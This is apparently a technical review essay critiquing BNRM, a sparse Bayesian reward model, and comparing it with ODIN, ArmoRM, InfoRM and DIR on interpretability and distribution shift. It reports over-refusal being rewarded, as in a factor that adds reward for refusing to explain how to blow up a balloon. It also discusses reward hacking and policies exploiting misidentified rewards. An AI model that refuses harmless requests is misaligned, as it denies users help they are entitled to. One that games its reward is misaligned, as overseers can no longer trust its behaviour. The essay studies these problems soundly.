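Duan and colleagues label the uncertainty about $\theta$ aleatoric and the uncertainty about $\Phi$ epistemic. The first label does not fit the model well. Each response has one $\theta$, so 1,000 people judging the same pair all judge the same two activation vectors, and their disagreement has to come from the Bradley-Terry formula. More votes on the pair would also reduce the uncertainty about $\theta$, so it is epistemic by the usual definition.

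Training does not make the variance of $\theta$ follow disagreement either. PURM averages the probability over its draws before taking the logarithm, so extra variance can improve the fit on a wrongly ranked pair. BNRM's ELBO takes the logarithm before averaging, and because $\log\sigma$ is concave, extra variance always worsens the fit, whether the ranking is right or wrong. Only the weak KL term keeps the distributions from collapsing to single points.

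We can estimate where these two forces balance. If $p$ is the predicted preference probability and $s_k^2$ is the variance that one factor's activation adds to the margin, the loss in fit is about $\tfrac12p(1-p)s_k^2$. For a narrow Weibull distribution, the KL term contributes about $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\log s_k^2$. The sum is smallest at

$$s_k^2\approx\frac{\eta}{p(1-p)} .$$

With all 1,024 factors active, a response would have a total variance of about 0.04 on an evenly split pair and 0.23 on a pair with a margin of 3. The variance is smallest where the model predicts the most disagreement between people, but aleatoric uncertainty should be largest there. It is also small compared with the variance of 3.29 already in the Bradley-Terry formula. A real encoder may not reach this optimum, but training pushes it toward it.

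The second label is more accurate. All the comparisons inform $\Phi$, so its uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, and its KL weight is about right for the smaller training set. But like the Bayesian linear head, this posterior is limited because it takes the backbone's features as given. It also treats the global weights as independent, while the Hessian of a linear head can capture posterior correlations between weights.

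For the Welsh tenancy clause, BNRM's uncertainty would depend on which factors the text activates. If it activates none, the reward and its variance are both 0, because a factor with a scale of zero gives zero in every draw. The low score is a sensible precaution for unfamiliar text, but the certainty is unjustified. If the clause activates a factor that was never active in training, exact inference would leave that factor's weight at its prior. A Gamma(1, 1) prior has a mean of 1, so the unknown factor would raise the mean reward, whereas the Bayesian linear head's normal prior has a mean of 0 and would leave it unchanged.

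### What non-negativity rules out

Since neither $\theta_k$ nor $\Phi_k$ can be negative, activating a factor cannot lower a reward. A standard head can give repetition a negative weight, but BNRM has to reward its absence instead. This works as long as repetition is bounded, because the constant that this adds to each reward cancels out of the reward margins.

Suppose each repeated phrase should cost 0.2, and the training answers contain at most 10. BNRM can learn a factor with the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(10-\text{repeats})$ and a weight of 0.2:

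| Repeated phrases | Contribution in a linear head | Contribution in BNRM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 50 | −10 | 0 |

Up to 10 repetitions, the two heads produce the same margins. Beyond that, BNRM's penalty stops growing, so an answer with 50 repetitions gets the same penalty as one with 10. An over-optimised policy can produce such repetitive answers, and a factor for length could keep adding reward as they get longer.

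The same limit applies in general because the formula for $\bar r$ adds up ReLUs with non-negative weights, so along any straight line through the feature space the reward can have a valley but not a peak. With length as a feature, BNRM's head, like a linear one, could not prefer a 200-word answer to both a 50-word and a 600-word one. Duan and colleagues respond to the general concern by arguing that the backbone is highly non-linear and can capture such preferences before the final layer. The backbone can do this if it learns a feature for "about the right length" in training, but the head cannot create the peak itself.

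Non-negativity also means that a factor can add reward for something bad. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe some of the factors with large global weights, and it called one of them "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply". The response that activated this factor most strongly was a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. The activation was 0.97 and the weight 0.0302, so the factor added about 0.03 to the refusal's reward. A helpful answer can still score higher, but only if it gets more reward from other factors.

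## Whether the factors can be identified and read

A name like "Safety Misfire" helps a reader only if the factor has one meaning and would reappear in another training run. Duan and colleagues claim both for BNRM, describing its factors as disentangled and its decomposition as unique apart from the factors' order and scale. Their argument starts from sparsity and non-negativity, which are different properties from disentanglement and uniqueness.

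### Four properties

A representation is sparse if few factors are active in each response, and non-negative if no activation or weight is below zero. Anyone can check both properties by looking at the activations and weights. Factors are disentangled if each tracks only one property of the response. Researchers have no single accepted definition of disentanglement, but the usual idea is that a change in one true property should change one learned factor (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*). Factors are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, up to order and scale.

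Each of the other three properties can hold without disentanglement:

| Property | An entangled example |
|---|---|
| Sparse | One factor is active for refusals and for one-line code, and is otherwise zero |
| Non-negative | Every factor is a sum of correctness and length, in different proportions |
| Identifiable | Principal components are unique up to sign (if their variances differ), but each may mix several properties |

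Disentangled factors need not be sparse either, since a pure length factor would be active in every response.

### Why the data alone cannot disentangle factors

Suppose the quality and length of answers are independent and normally distributed, with standardised values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Now define

$$u_1=\frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{v_1-v_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normal variables. A model that starts from them can undo the mixing internally and generate exactly the same answers as one that starts from quality and length, so no number of answers can show which model is right. But $u_1$ and $u_2$ are entangled, because lengthening an answer changes both.

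Locatello and colleagues prove that a similar construction exists for any independent factors with a probability density. It scrambles the factors completely without changing their range or joint distribution. If the true factors are non-negative and mostly close to zero, the scrambled ones are too. BNRM's independent gamma priors therefore do not rule out entangled factors.

The theorem applies when there are no restrictions on the model or the data. Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement may still be possible in practice under suitable assumptions, which they ask researchers to state. The theorem also concerns learning from observations alone, whereas a reward model also learns from human choices. But the choices depend only on the total reward, so they give no direct information about its parts.

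They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known true factors, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. The seed and the regularisation strength seemed to affect disentanglement more than the method did. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without the true labels. A good-looking set of factors from one run is therefore weak evidence that the method generally produces such factors.

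### When a non-negative factorisation is unique

Non-negative matrix factorisation does restrict the model, because the data must be a weighted sum of the factors. In *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis and Rajkó (2022) study when this restriction makes the factors unique. They write the data table as $R=CS^\top$, where $C$ and $S$ are non-negative and have one column per factor.

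With two factors, the condition is that in each table, each factor has a positive entry somewhere the other has a zero. The housing and cooking topics meet it for words, because "rent" occurs only in the housing topic and "flour" only in the cooking topic. To meet it for documents, at least one document must be only about housing and at least one only about cooking. If every document contains some of both topics, other pairs of topics fit the word counts equally well.

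For more factors, Gillis and Rajkó prove that one column of $C$, say the $k$th, is unique up to scale under these conditions:

- The rank of $R$ equals the number of factors. (The rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of other columns.)
- Some row of $S$ is zero except for factor $k$, which they call a selective window.
- The rows of $C$ in which factor $k$ is zero still have a rank of one less than the number of factors, so the other factors vary independently there.

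To guarantee all the factors this way, each would need its own selective window and zero region.

### BNRM's claim of uniqueness

Duan and colleagues cite this work and say that BNRM satisfies the selective-window condition and a sparsity constraint, and that this "mathematically guarantees" a unique decomposition. In BNRM, however, $R$ has one row per response and only one column, the reward. With weights $\Phi=(1,1)$, a reward of 3 could come from the activations $\theta=(3,0)$, $(1,2)$ or $(0,3)$. Adding more responses doesn't remove the ambiguity, because each new reward has its own unknown activations.

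The conditions of the theorem fail for the same reason. A table with one column has a rank of at most 1, while BNRM has 1,024 factors. $S$ has a single row, the weight vector $\Phi$, so a selective window would require all but one of the weights to be zero, but Duan and colleagues list three factors with weights of about 0.03. The rewards determine only the factorisation with a single factor, the reward itself.

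Gillis and Rajkó also give a way to construct alternatives. Their method lowers one factor's weight and moves its effect into another factor's activations:

$$(\theta_1+\varepsilon\theta_3)\,\Phi_1+\theta_3\,(\Phi_3-\varepsilon\Phi_1)=\theta_1\Phi_1+\theta_3\Phi_3 .$$

Applied to the earlier example of responses A and B, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives:

| Factor | Weight, first version | Activations in A and B | Weight, second version | Activations in A and B |
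|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 1.0 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 and 0.8 |
| Clear layout | 0.5 | 0 and 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 and 1.0 |
| Length | 0.1 | 1.0 and 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 and 3.0 |
| Reward | | 2.1 and 1.3 | | 2.1 and 1.3 |

The second version gives a longer answer exactly the same extra reward as the first version does, even though its weight on length is zero, because its factor for correct steps now increases with length. A near-zero weight on a factor called "length" therefore doesn't show that the reward ignores length.

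### What the shared encoder adds

In BNRM, one encoder computes the activations for all responses, so they cannot be set freely for each response. With a fixed backbone, the mean reward is a weighted sum of ReLUs of the backbone's features. The reward surface has a crease where each factor switches on. If we knew the reward everywhere in feature space, these creases would largely determine the factors, and two factors with different creases could not usually be mixed without changing the reward.

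This is a real constraint, but training falls far short of it. The layer that computes the scales has about 2.1 million parameters on Gemma-2B, and the smaller training set has 40,000 comparisons, so many different parameter values can fit the same choices. Two factors that are active in every training response have no creases in the data and can be mixed freely. For the Gemma models, training also changes the backbone, which could learn a feature for the mixed factor directly. Even a factor with a unique crease might respond to several properties of the text.

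A prior can also favor one of several solutions that fit equally well. But the Gamma(1, 1) prior in BNRM's algorithm pushes activations away from zero. In the example with a reward of 3, its penalty of $m-\log m$ per activation totals 4.24 for activations of 2.9 and 0.1, 2.31 for 1 and 2, and 2.19 for 1.5 and 1.5. The prior therefore weakly favors an even split, the least sparse choice.

Adding columns to the reward table would help much more. The image classifier of Hu and colleagues has a column of weights for each class, so the rank condition could hold for as many factors as there are classes. A reward model could get more columns from judges who weight the factors differently. If one judge cares only about the first factor and another only about the second, activations of $(1,2)$ give them rewards of 1 and 2, and $(3,0)$ gives them 3 and 0. Each judge's rewards then provide a selective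 window onto one factor. BNRM loses this information because it pools everyone's choices into one weight vector.

### Factors named by GPT-5

Duan and colleagues named the 20 factors with the largest weights by showing GPT-5 the responses that activated each one most strongly. The prompt for factor 343, "Safety Misfire", gives a count of 149 such responses, 108 of them from the Safety part of RewardBench. GPT-5 had to give a name of two to five words, an explanation, three patterns and a judgment on whether the factor marks good, bad or mixed behaviour. The prompt included no responses with low activation for comparison. Duan and colleagues also report no test of whether the names predict a factor's activation on new responses.

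GPT-5's descriptions of the three published factors don't fit the claim of disentanglement well. Factor 343 responds to refusals of harmless questions, to explicit instructions for crime and to answers that echo the question. Factor 238, "Terse one-liners & refusals", responds to safety refusals and to very short text transformations, such as a sentence in alternating capitals. A refusal can therefore activate both. Factor 491, "Step-by-step instructional writing", is more coherent, but GPT-5 describes it as capturing style more than correctness. It rewards numbered steps, lists and clear subheadings, which are superficial cues that the global weights are supposed to suppress.

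Duan and colleagues also sorted factors into seven semantic families and looked for the same families in two further runs, a model built on Gemma-2-2B and a model trained on the Skywork preferences. They conclude that BNRM recovers all seven in every setting, but their own table shows otherwise:

| Setting | Families found, out of 7 | Factors listed | Factors in more than one family |
|---|---|---|---|
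| Main model | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| Second run | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Third run | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Different base model | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Different dataset | 7 | 8 | 4 |

Only four families appear in every setting, and the one for mathematical and concise problem-solving is missing from two. A more serious problem is that some factors are listed under more than one family. In the second run, factor 823 is listed under both safety refusal and unsafe compliance, as is factor 662 in the model trained on Skywork data. These factors may track dangerous subjects rather than how the response handles them. If so, they add reward to both refusals and harmful answers and do not help to choose between them. In the Gemma-2 model, factor 146 is listed under overly shallow answers, step-by-step guidance and unsafe compliance.

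Four of the seven families describe faults: repetition of the prompt, shallow answers, chaotic output and unsafe compliance. When "unsafe compliance" is active, it adds to the score unless its weight is zero, as "Safety Misfire" does, although a reader would expect it to lower the score.

The recurring families show that the runs learned some similar themes. But any reward model trained on these data would probably learn something about refusals and lists, and the paper includes no standard model for comparison. A stricter test would run all the models on the same responses and match factors by the correlation of their activations.

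### Amplification and error correction

Duan and colleagues also compare which response the activations favour before and after the global weights are applied. In 1,936 test pairs (64.9%), the activations already favour the chosen response, and the weights increase its margin. In another 761 (25.5%), the activations favour the rejected response, and the weights correct this by suppressing the misleading factors. Duan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that BNRM is a robust proxy for human preferences.

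The two groups make up 90.4% of the test set, so accuracy would be at least that high if every pair in them ended up correctly ranked. But the default model for this analysis, based on Gemma-2B, averages 72.5% on RewardBench, and the unequal sizes of the benchmark's four parts cannot explain such a large gap. Either many of these pairs are still ranked wrongly, or the counts come from a different model.

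Any linear head can show this kind of correction. In the first version of the three-factor example, the activations add up to 3.0 for A and 4.5 for B, so B would win without weights. The weights change the totals to 2.1 for A and 1.3 for B, so A wins. A standard head with the same features and weights would give the same scores. To show that BNRM does something a standard head does not, the paper would need to report the same counts for a Bradley-Terry head, as well as the number of pairs in which the weights turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

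More fundamentally, the counts depend on the scale of the factors, which is arbitrary even under the uniqueness that Duan and colleagues claim. If we divide the length activations by 10 and multiply the length weight by 10, every reward stays the same. But the activations now add up to 2.1 for A and 1.8 for B, so they favour A even before weighting. The pair therefore moves from the error-correction group to the group that was right from the start.

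### Length heads and named attributes

An older way to separate factors is to label them. In 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced ODIN, a reward model with two linear heads on one backbone. Training fits the sum of the heads to the preferences, while pushing one head to correlate with response length and the other not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second head. In their experiments, this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and improved the resulting policy.

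The theorem of Locatello and colleagues is not an obstacle here, because a program can count a response's length and supply it as a label. However, developers must know which bias to remove. Duan and colleagues object that supervised corrections of this kind usually generalise poorly beyond the bias they target. This is plausible, but their experiments don't include ODIN as a baseline.

Named-attribute heads extend the same approach to several properties. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues also published in 2024, learns to predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a second network weights them according to the prompt. Its outputs are named from the start, and anyone can check them against new ratings. Duan and colleagues list it at 90.8% on RewardBench, compared with 93.1% for a Skywork Bradley-Terry model and 93.6% for BNRM trained on top of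 that model. The models were trained on different data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using named attributes. The main drawback is the need for attribute ratings. Luo and colleagues point out that detailed human labels are expensive and that labels from GPT models can introduce biases.

### Principal components of preference differences

Luo and colleagues avoid attribute ratings by using the principal components of preference differences as reward heads, the approach that P3L adapted. They compute the components from about 550,000 pairs. For a new attribute, they weight 100 heads by how well each predicts a few labelled pairs.

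Some heads do well on particular attributes. With a Gemma-2B reward model as the backbone, head 9 was right on 79.8% of the user-friendliness pairs and 96.4% of the humor pairs, while a single trained head scored 50.6% and 69.0%. Head 9's scores are inflated, because it was chosen as the best of 100 heads on the same test pairs. But with 80 to 90 pairs per attribute, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64%, so chance alone doesn't explain the results.

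Head 9 best predicted both user-friendliness and humor, and head 12 best predicted both storytelling and linguistic creativity. A head that predicts two attributes is useful, but it is disentangled only if the two are really one property. Principal components must also be perpendicular, while the directions for attributes such as helpfulness and detail need not be.

As an important control, Luo and colleagues tested heads with random weights, combined in the same way. The table gives the better of their two random versions. RPR is the benchmark with the attributes above.

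| Test and backbone | Single trained head | 100 random heads | 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma-2B | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR, Llama-3-8B | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

On Gemma-2B, random heads provide about two thirds or more of the improvement over the single head. Most of the gain there comes from having many different heads and a few labels to choose between them, which does not require any head to have a meaning. On Llama-3-8B, random heads help much less, so the components themselves contribute something. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manually inspect the heads to identify what each represents.

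### Sparse autoencoders

Recent work takes the factors from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activation vector $h$ as a combination of many features, few of them active at once:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,a .$$

Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ and penalises having many active features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a pretrained autoencoder into a reward model called SARM, so that a score can be traced to a few features. It uses ordinary preference pairs, without attribute labels. *SAFER* (2025) leaves the reward model as it is. It runs the chosen and rejected responses from a safety dataset through the model and looks in one layer's activations for features associated with safety.

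An autoencoder's features must reproduce thousands of numbers for each piece of text, while BNRM's factors only have to add up to a single number. If two features point in the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the vector $(1,2)$ can only come from activations of 1 and 2. The features still aren't guaranteed to be unique. The autoencoder in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) has 16,384 features for vectors with about a quarter as many entries, so many combinations can produce the same vector, and the choice between them depends on the preference for sparsity.

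The same paper shows how easily a feature can be mislabeled. It compares 1,000 high-reward reasoning texts with 1,000 low-reward ones, after removing very short and badly repetitive texts. The high-reward texts still have a longer median length, so a feature that is more active in them might track sound reasoning, length, or whether the solution was finished. ODIN has the reverse problem, because its quality head must not correlate with length and will therefore undervalue complete solutions if they are longer.

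### An intervention test

We can find out what a factor measures by changing one property of a response and recording the change in every factor's contribution, $\theta_k\Phi_k$. RM-Bench already has suitable responses, which differ in style and in subtle errors. The contribution is a better measure than the activation $\Phi_k$ because the activation's arbitrary scale cancels in the product. If the factors are disentangled, adding Markdown and inserting an error should change the contributions of different factors.

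Suppose the edit pads an answer with restatements and raises its length activation by 2. The two versions of the three-factor example respond as follows:

| Factor | Change, first version | Change, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 0 | +0.2 |
| Clear layout | 0 | 0 |
| Length | +0.2 | 0 |
| Total reward | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The test shows that "correct steps" is the wrong name for the factor in the second version. Duan and colleagues report no such test of individual factors.

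A second check would test the names directly by showing people a factor's name and two new responses, then asking them to guess which response activates the factor more. If they are right about half the time, the name helps them no better than chance.

We can also check what a factor measures by removing it and seeing which pairs of responses change order. The change in each reward is known in advance because it is just the factor's contribution. Removing "Step-by-step instructional writing" should mostly affect the order of pairs that differ in format. If it also reverses many pairs that differ only in correctness, the factor measures something else as well.

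The total in the padding example is the same in both versions. It is a margin between two responses to the same prompt, which preference data can determine even when they cannot determine the factors. Developers worried about length bias can therefore measure it in the reward itself, without relying on any factor's name.

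## Whether factored rewards hold up under distribution shift

The sum of BNRM's factors could be a better reward than a standard model's even if nobody can say what the factors mean. Duan and colleagues claim it is, especially when the data change after training.

Three kinds of distribution shift matter for reward models. The prompts can be new, as when a model trained on English chat scores a tenancy clause in Welsh. The responses can be new even on familiar prompts, because best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning favour texts that the starting model rarely wrote. Finally, a link between style and quality may no longer hold. If longer answers were usually better in training, rewarding length works well there but fails on a test where the longer answers contain the errors.

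Epistemic uncertainty can help with new prompts and new responses, since their features may lie outside the training data. It helps much less when a feature such as length stops tracking quality, because long and short answers both still resemble the training data.

### The fitted reward depends on who wrote the responses

A reward model can misjudge new responses even with unlimited training data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward depends on the policy that wrote the responses, unless people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

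Suppose both responses in every comparison come from a policy $\pi$. Setting the derivative of the expected log-loss to zero for each response $y$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

The fitted reward reproduces a response's average win rate against the responses in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular one. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the true reward reproduces these averages for every response distribution $\pi$; otherwise, changing $\pi$ generally changes the fitted reward.

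Munos and colleagues describe a population of three groups, each with one firm preference and no other. With groups of equal size, two thirds of people prefer B to A, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer C to B. Solving the equation for this population gives these rewards:

| Responses in the data | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
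| 80% C, 10% each of A and B | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 80% A, 10% each of B and C | 0 | 0.48 | −0.48 |

When C dominates the data, A gets the highest reward because it usually beats C. The model then predicts that 72% of people prefer A to B, although only 33% do. When A dominates the data, B gets the highest reward.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy but normally leaves the reward model unchanged, so the scores still measure performance against the old policy's responses. BNRM has the same limitation because it gives each response one reward and uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly. This removes the dependence on the policy $\pi$ if data are unlimited, but a model trained on a limited dataset must still extrapolate to unfamiliar responses.

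### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

A reward model can pass every test on data like its training data and still have learned the wrong reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

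| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These poor policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the successful ones did, so the reinforcement learning had worked as intended and the reward was at fault. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

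Some of the errors came from distractor features, which do not affect the true reward but happen to correlate with it. The reaching robot spun its arm because high speeds came with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and removing the distractors greatly improved its policy. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because there the model had learned the wrong function of a feature the reward needs, the distance to the mouth.

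Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution. This worsened performance because the policy learned to exploit the network that estimated the penalty.

### When a sparse model keeps the wrong factor

Duan and colleagues argue that BNRM's sparsity removes such distractors automatically. This would be a considerable advantage over ODIN and similar methods, which require researchers to identify the bias in advance.

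But a sparse model chooses its factors by how well they predict the training data. Suppose it has one factor for quality, which agrees with people's choices 75% of the time, and one for length, which agrees 80% of the time. Their errors are independent. Then the link between length and quality reverses, so that length agrees with only 20% of choices:

| Factors kept | Training log-loss | Log-loss after the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
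|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75% |
| Length | 0.500 | 1.332 | 20% |
| Both | 0.415 | 1.061 | 20% |

A model limited to one factor keeps length, and it does worse after the shift than the model with both factors. Nothing in the training data shows that length is the spurious factor. Methods for finding invariant features usually compare several training environments, such as one where longer answers are better and one where they aren't, but BNRM pools all its comparisons.

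Sparsity can still remove factors that look useful only by chance. With 100 comparisons and 1,000 irrelevant factors, one or two factors will probably agree with at least 65 of the choices. A modest penalty removes most such factors, because each improves the fit only slightly. The benefit should therefore shrink as the data grow.

A reward model can learn to rely on a spurious feature from very few examples. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added pairs to a dataset in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one was in bold. These pairs made up 0.7% of the training data. A Bradley-Terry model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time, compared with 49.0% without the added pairs. Only the bold text can explain the preference in these pairs, so even a sparse model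 might keep a factor for it.

Duan and colleagues also give a bound on the generalisation gap that contains the term $\sqrt{s}/\mu_s(\Phi)$. Here $s$ is the number of active factors, and $\mu_s$ measures how far any $s$ columns of the dictionary $\Phi$ are from being linearly dependent. BNRM's dictionary has only one row, so any two of its columns are dependent. With two or more active factors, $\mu_s$ is therefore zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem they cite, by Mehta and Gray (2013), also concerns new samples from the training distribution, but they apply it to distribution shift.

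### BNRM on new prompts

The main experiments train reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets, with two backbones of about 2 billion parameters. The tests use 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and several other benchmarks. On RewardBench the accuracies are:

| Backbone and training pairs | Bradley-Terry | InfoRM | BNRM | BNRM's gain over Bradley-Terry | Same gain on held-out Unified-Feedback |
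|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 40,000 | 75.7% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 400,000 | 77.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 2.0 | 2.2 |

BNRM beats the standard model in every row. To count as robust to shift, it should gain more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, but with 400,000 pairs the two gains are about the same. It gains more on unfamiliar data only with the smaller training set, as one would expect if sparsity mainly removes chance correlations. An exception is HHH Alignment, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, where BNRM gained about 13 points on Gemma-2B with either amount of data.

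Nearly two thirds of the 8-point gain in the first row comes from the Safety part of RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 80.9%. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 43.3%, which is still worse than guessing. The backbone matters more than the head. A Bradley-Terry model on Gemma-2-2B trained on 40,000 pairs scores higher than BNRM on Gemma-2B trained on 400,000.

In a larger test, Duan and colleagues replaced the head of a public 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with BNRM's and trained the model for one more epoch on Skywork preference data. RewardBench accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. This gain is small, about equal to the standard error of a single score on the roughly 3,000 test pairs, although testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that. The extra training could also account for the difference, because the original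 model didn't get another epoch with its ordinary head.

Duan and colleagues report no results on RewardBench 2, which would be a better test because most of its prompts are unpublished. All the BNRM results described here come from the team that developed it.

### Small datasets and noisy labels

In its most striking result, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched the RewardBench score of a Bradley-Terry model trained on 20,000. The baseline may have needed more training. At the batch size in the paper's table of settings, two epochs on 1,000 pairs are only about 83 updates, and BNRM's learning rate was five times the baseline's. The higher learning rate could also explain why BNRM reached 71.75% validation accuracy after a quarter of an epoch, which most baselines struggled to reach after one and a half.

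To test robustness to noise, Duan and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the training labels. The RewardBench accuracies with 40,000 pairs were:

| Backbone | Bradley-Terry, clean | Bradley-Terry, noisy | BNRM, clean | BNRM, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 64.5% | 61.1% | 72.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% | 80.6% |

On Gemma-2-2B, BNRM scored higher when a quarter of its labels were reversed than when none were. Reversed labels don't contain useful information, so this must be chance variation between runs, and differences of about a point elsewhere in the tables could also be chance. BNRM's 13-point lead over the Bradley-Terry model trained on noisy labels is too large to attribute to chance.

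Random noise is a different problem from a broken link, however. Reversing a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random changes a preference probability $p$ to $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, a preference of 90% becomes 70%. The margin shrinks but keeps its sign, so with enough data the model would still learn the right order. Resistance to such noise shows that a model overfits less, but not that it can ignore a feature that is misleading throughout the data.

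### InfoRM's information bottleneck

The strongest baseline, InfoRM, compresses the features so that only information about preferences should remain. Miao, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *InfoRM* (2024). An encoder turns the backbone's output for each response into a distribution over a short code $h$, and a small network $g$, the decoder, turns a sample of $h$ into the reward. In the usual variational form, the loss for one pair is

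$$-\log\sigma\big(g(h^+)-g(h^-)\big)+\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(h^+)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I))+\mathrm{KL}(q(h^-)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I))\big].$$

The KL terms penalize every detail the code keeps about the text. A detail that doesn't help predict choices only increases the loss, so training should remove it. This trade-off between compression and prediction is called an information bottleneck.

InfoRM and BNRM both give each response a random code, penalize the code's distance from a prior, and add a non-linear layer to the standard head. InfoRM has no non-negative factors and no distribution over global weights, yet on RewardBench it comes within 1.3 points of BNRM in three settings and beats it by 1.2 in the fourth. It also scores slightly higher on HHH Alignment in one setting (83.9% to 83.6%). Much of BNRM's gain may therefore come from what the two methods share. The comparison is imperfect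 because the networks and learning rates differ, but it is the closest substitute for the missing control.

The bottleneck has the same weakness as sparsity. In the example with two factors, quality provides 0.19 bits of information about people's choices and length provides 0.28, so a code with room for only one of them would keep length. Li and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that InfoRM does not explicitly constrain known biases and so cannot guarantee that it removes them.

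A later paper on the method, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), uses the codes to detect responses that exploit the reward model. It measures how far a response's code lies from those of the starting model's responses, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)} .$$

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much codes vary in each direction. A code 3 units from the mean is at distance 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but at distance 1 where the standard deviation is 3. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than normal responses from either the starting model or the model after reinforcement learning. Developers can use the distance to detect unusual new responses during training. It would be less useful for detecting a policy's shift towards a familiar style,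 such as answers that are long but within the normal range.

### Removing a named bias with DIR

The method of Li and colleagues, Debiasing via Information optimization for RMs (DIR), takes the information-theoretic approach further by naming the bias to remove. For a bias label $b$, such as which response is longer, the objective is

$$\max\; I(\text{choice};\,x,y_1,y_2)-\lambda\, I(\text{choice};\,b),$$

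where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Maximising the first term leads to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, a small classifier $q$ learns to predict $b$ from the difference $\Delta h$ between the two responses' features, and the backbone learns features that make this prediction fail. The penalty for a batch of $B$ pairs is

$$\frac1B\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta h_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j}\log q(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\Big].$$

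If the two labels are equally common, the penalty is 1.10 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and zero when it can only guess. The paper's printed loss has the opposite sign, which would increase the information, but this is probably a misprint. Unlike ODIN's penalty on correlation, this penalty can also detect non-linear dependence.

Li and colleagues tested DIR and InfoRM on a bias of their own making. They took human comparisons from HelpSteer3 and added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one response in many of the pairs. For the test, they added it to the rejected responses only. A reward model that ignores the sentence would be just as accurate with it as without it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most heavily altered training set, in which 80% of the data contained the sentence:

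| Share of added sentences in the preferred response | Bradley-Terry | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +8.4 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| 50% | −1.0 | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| 70% | −6.7 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

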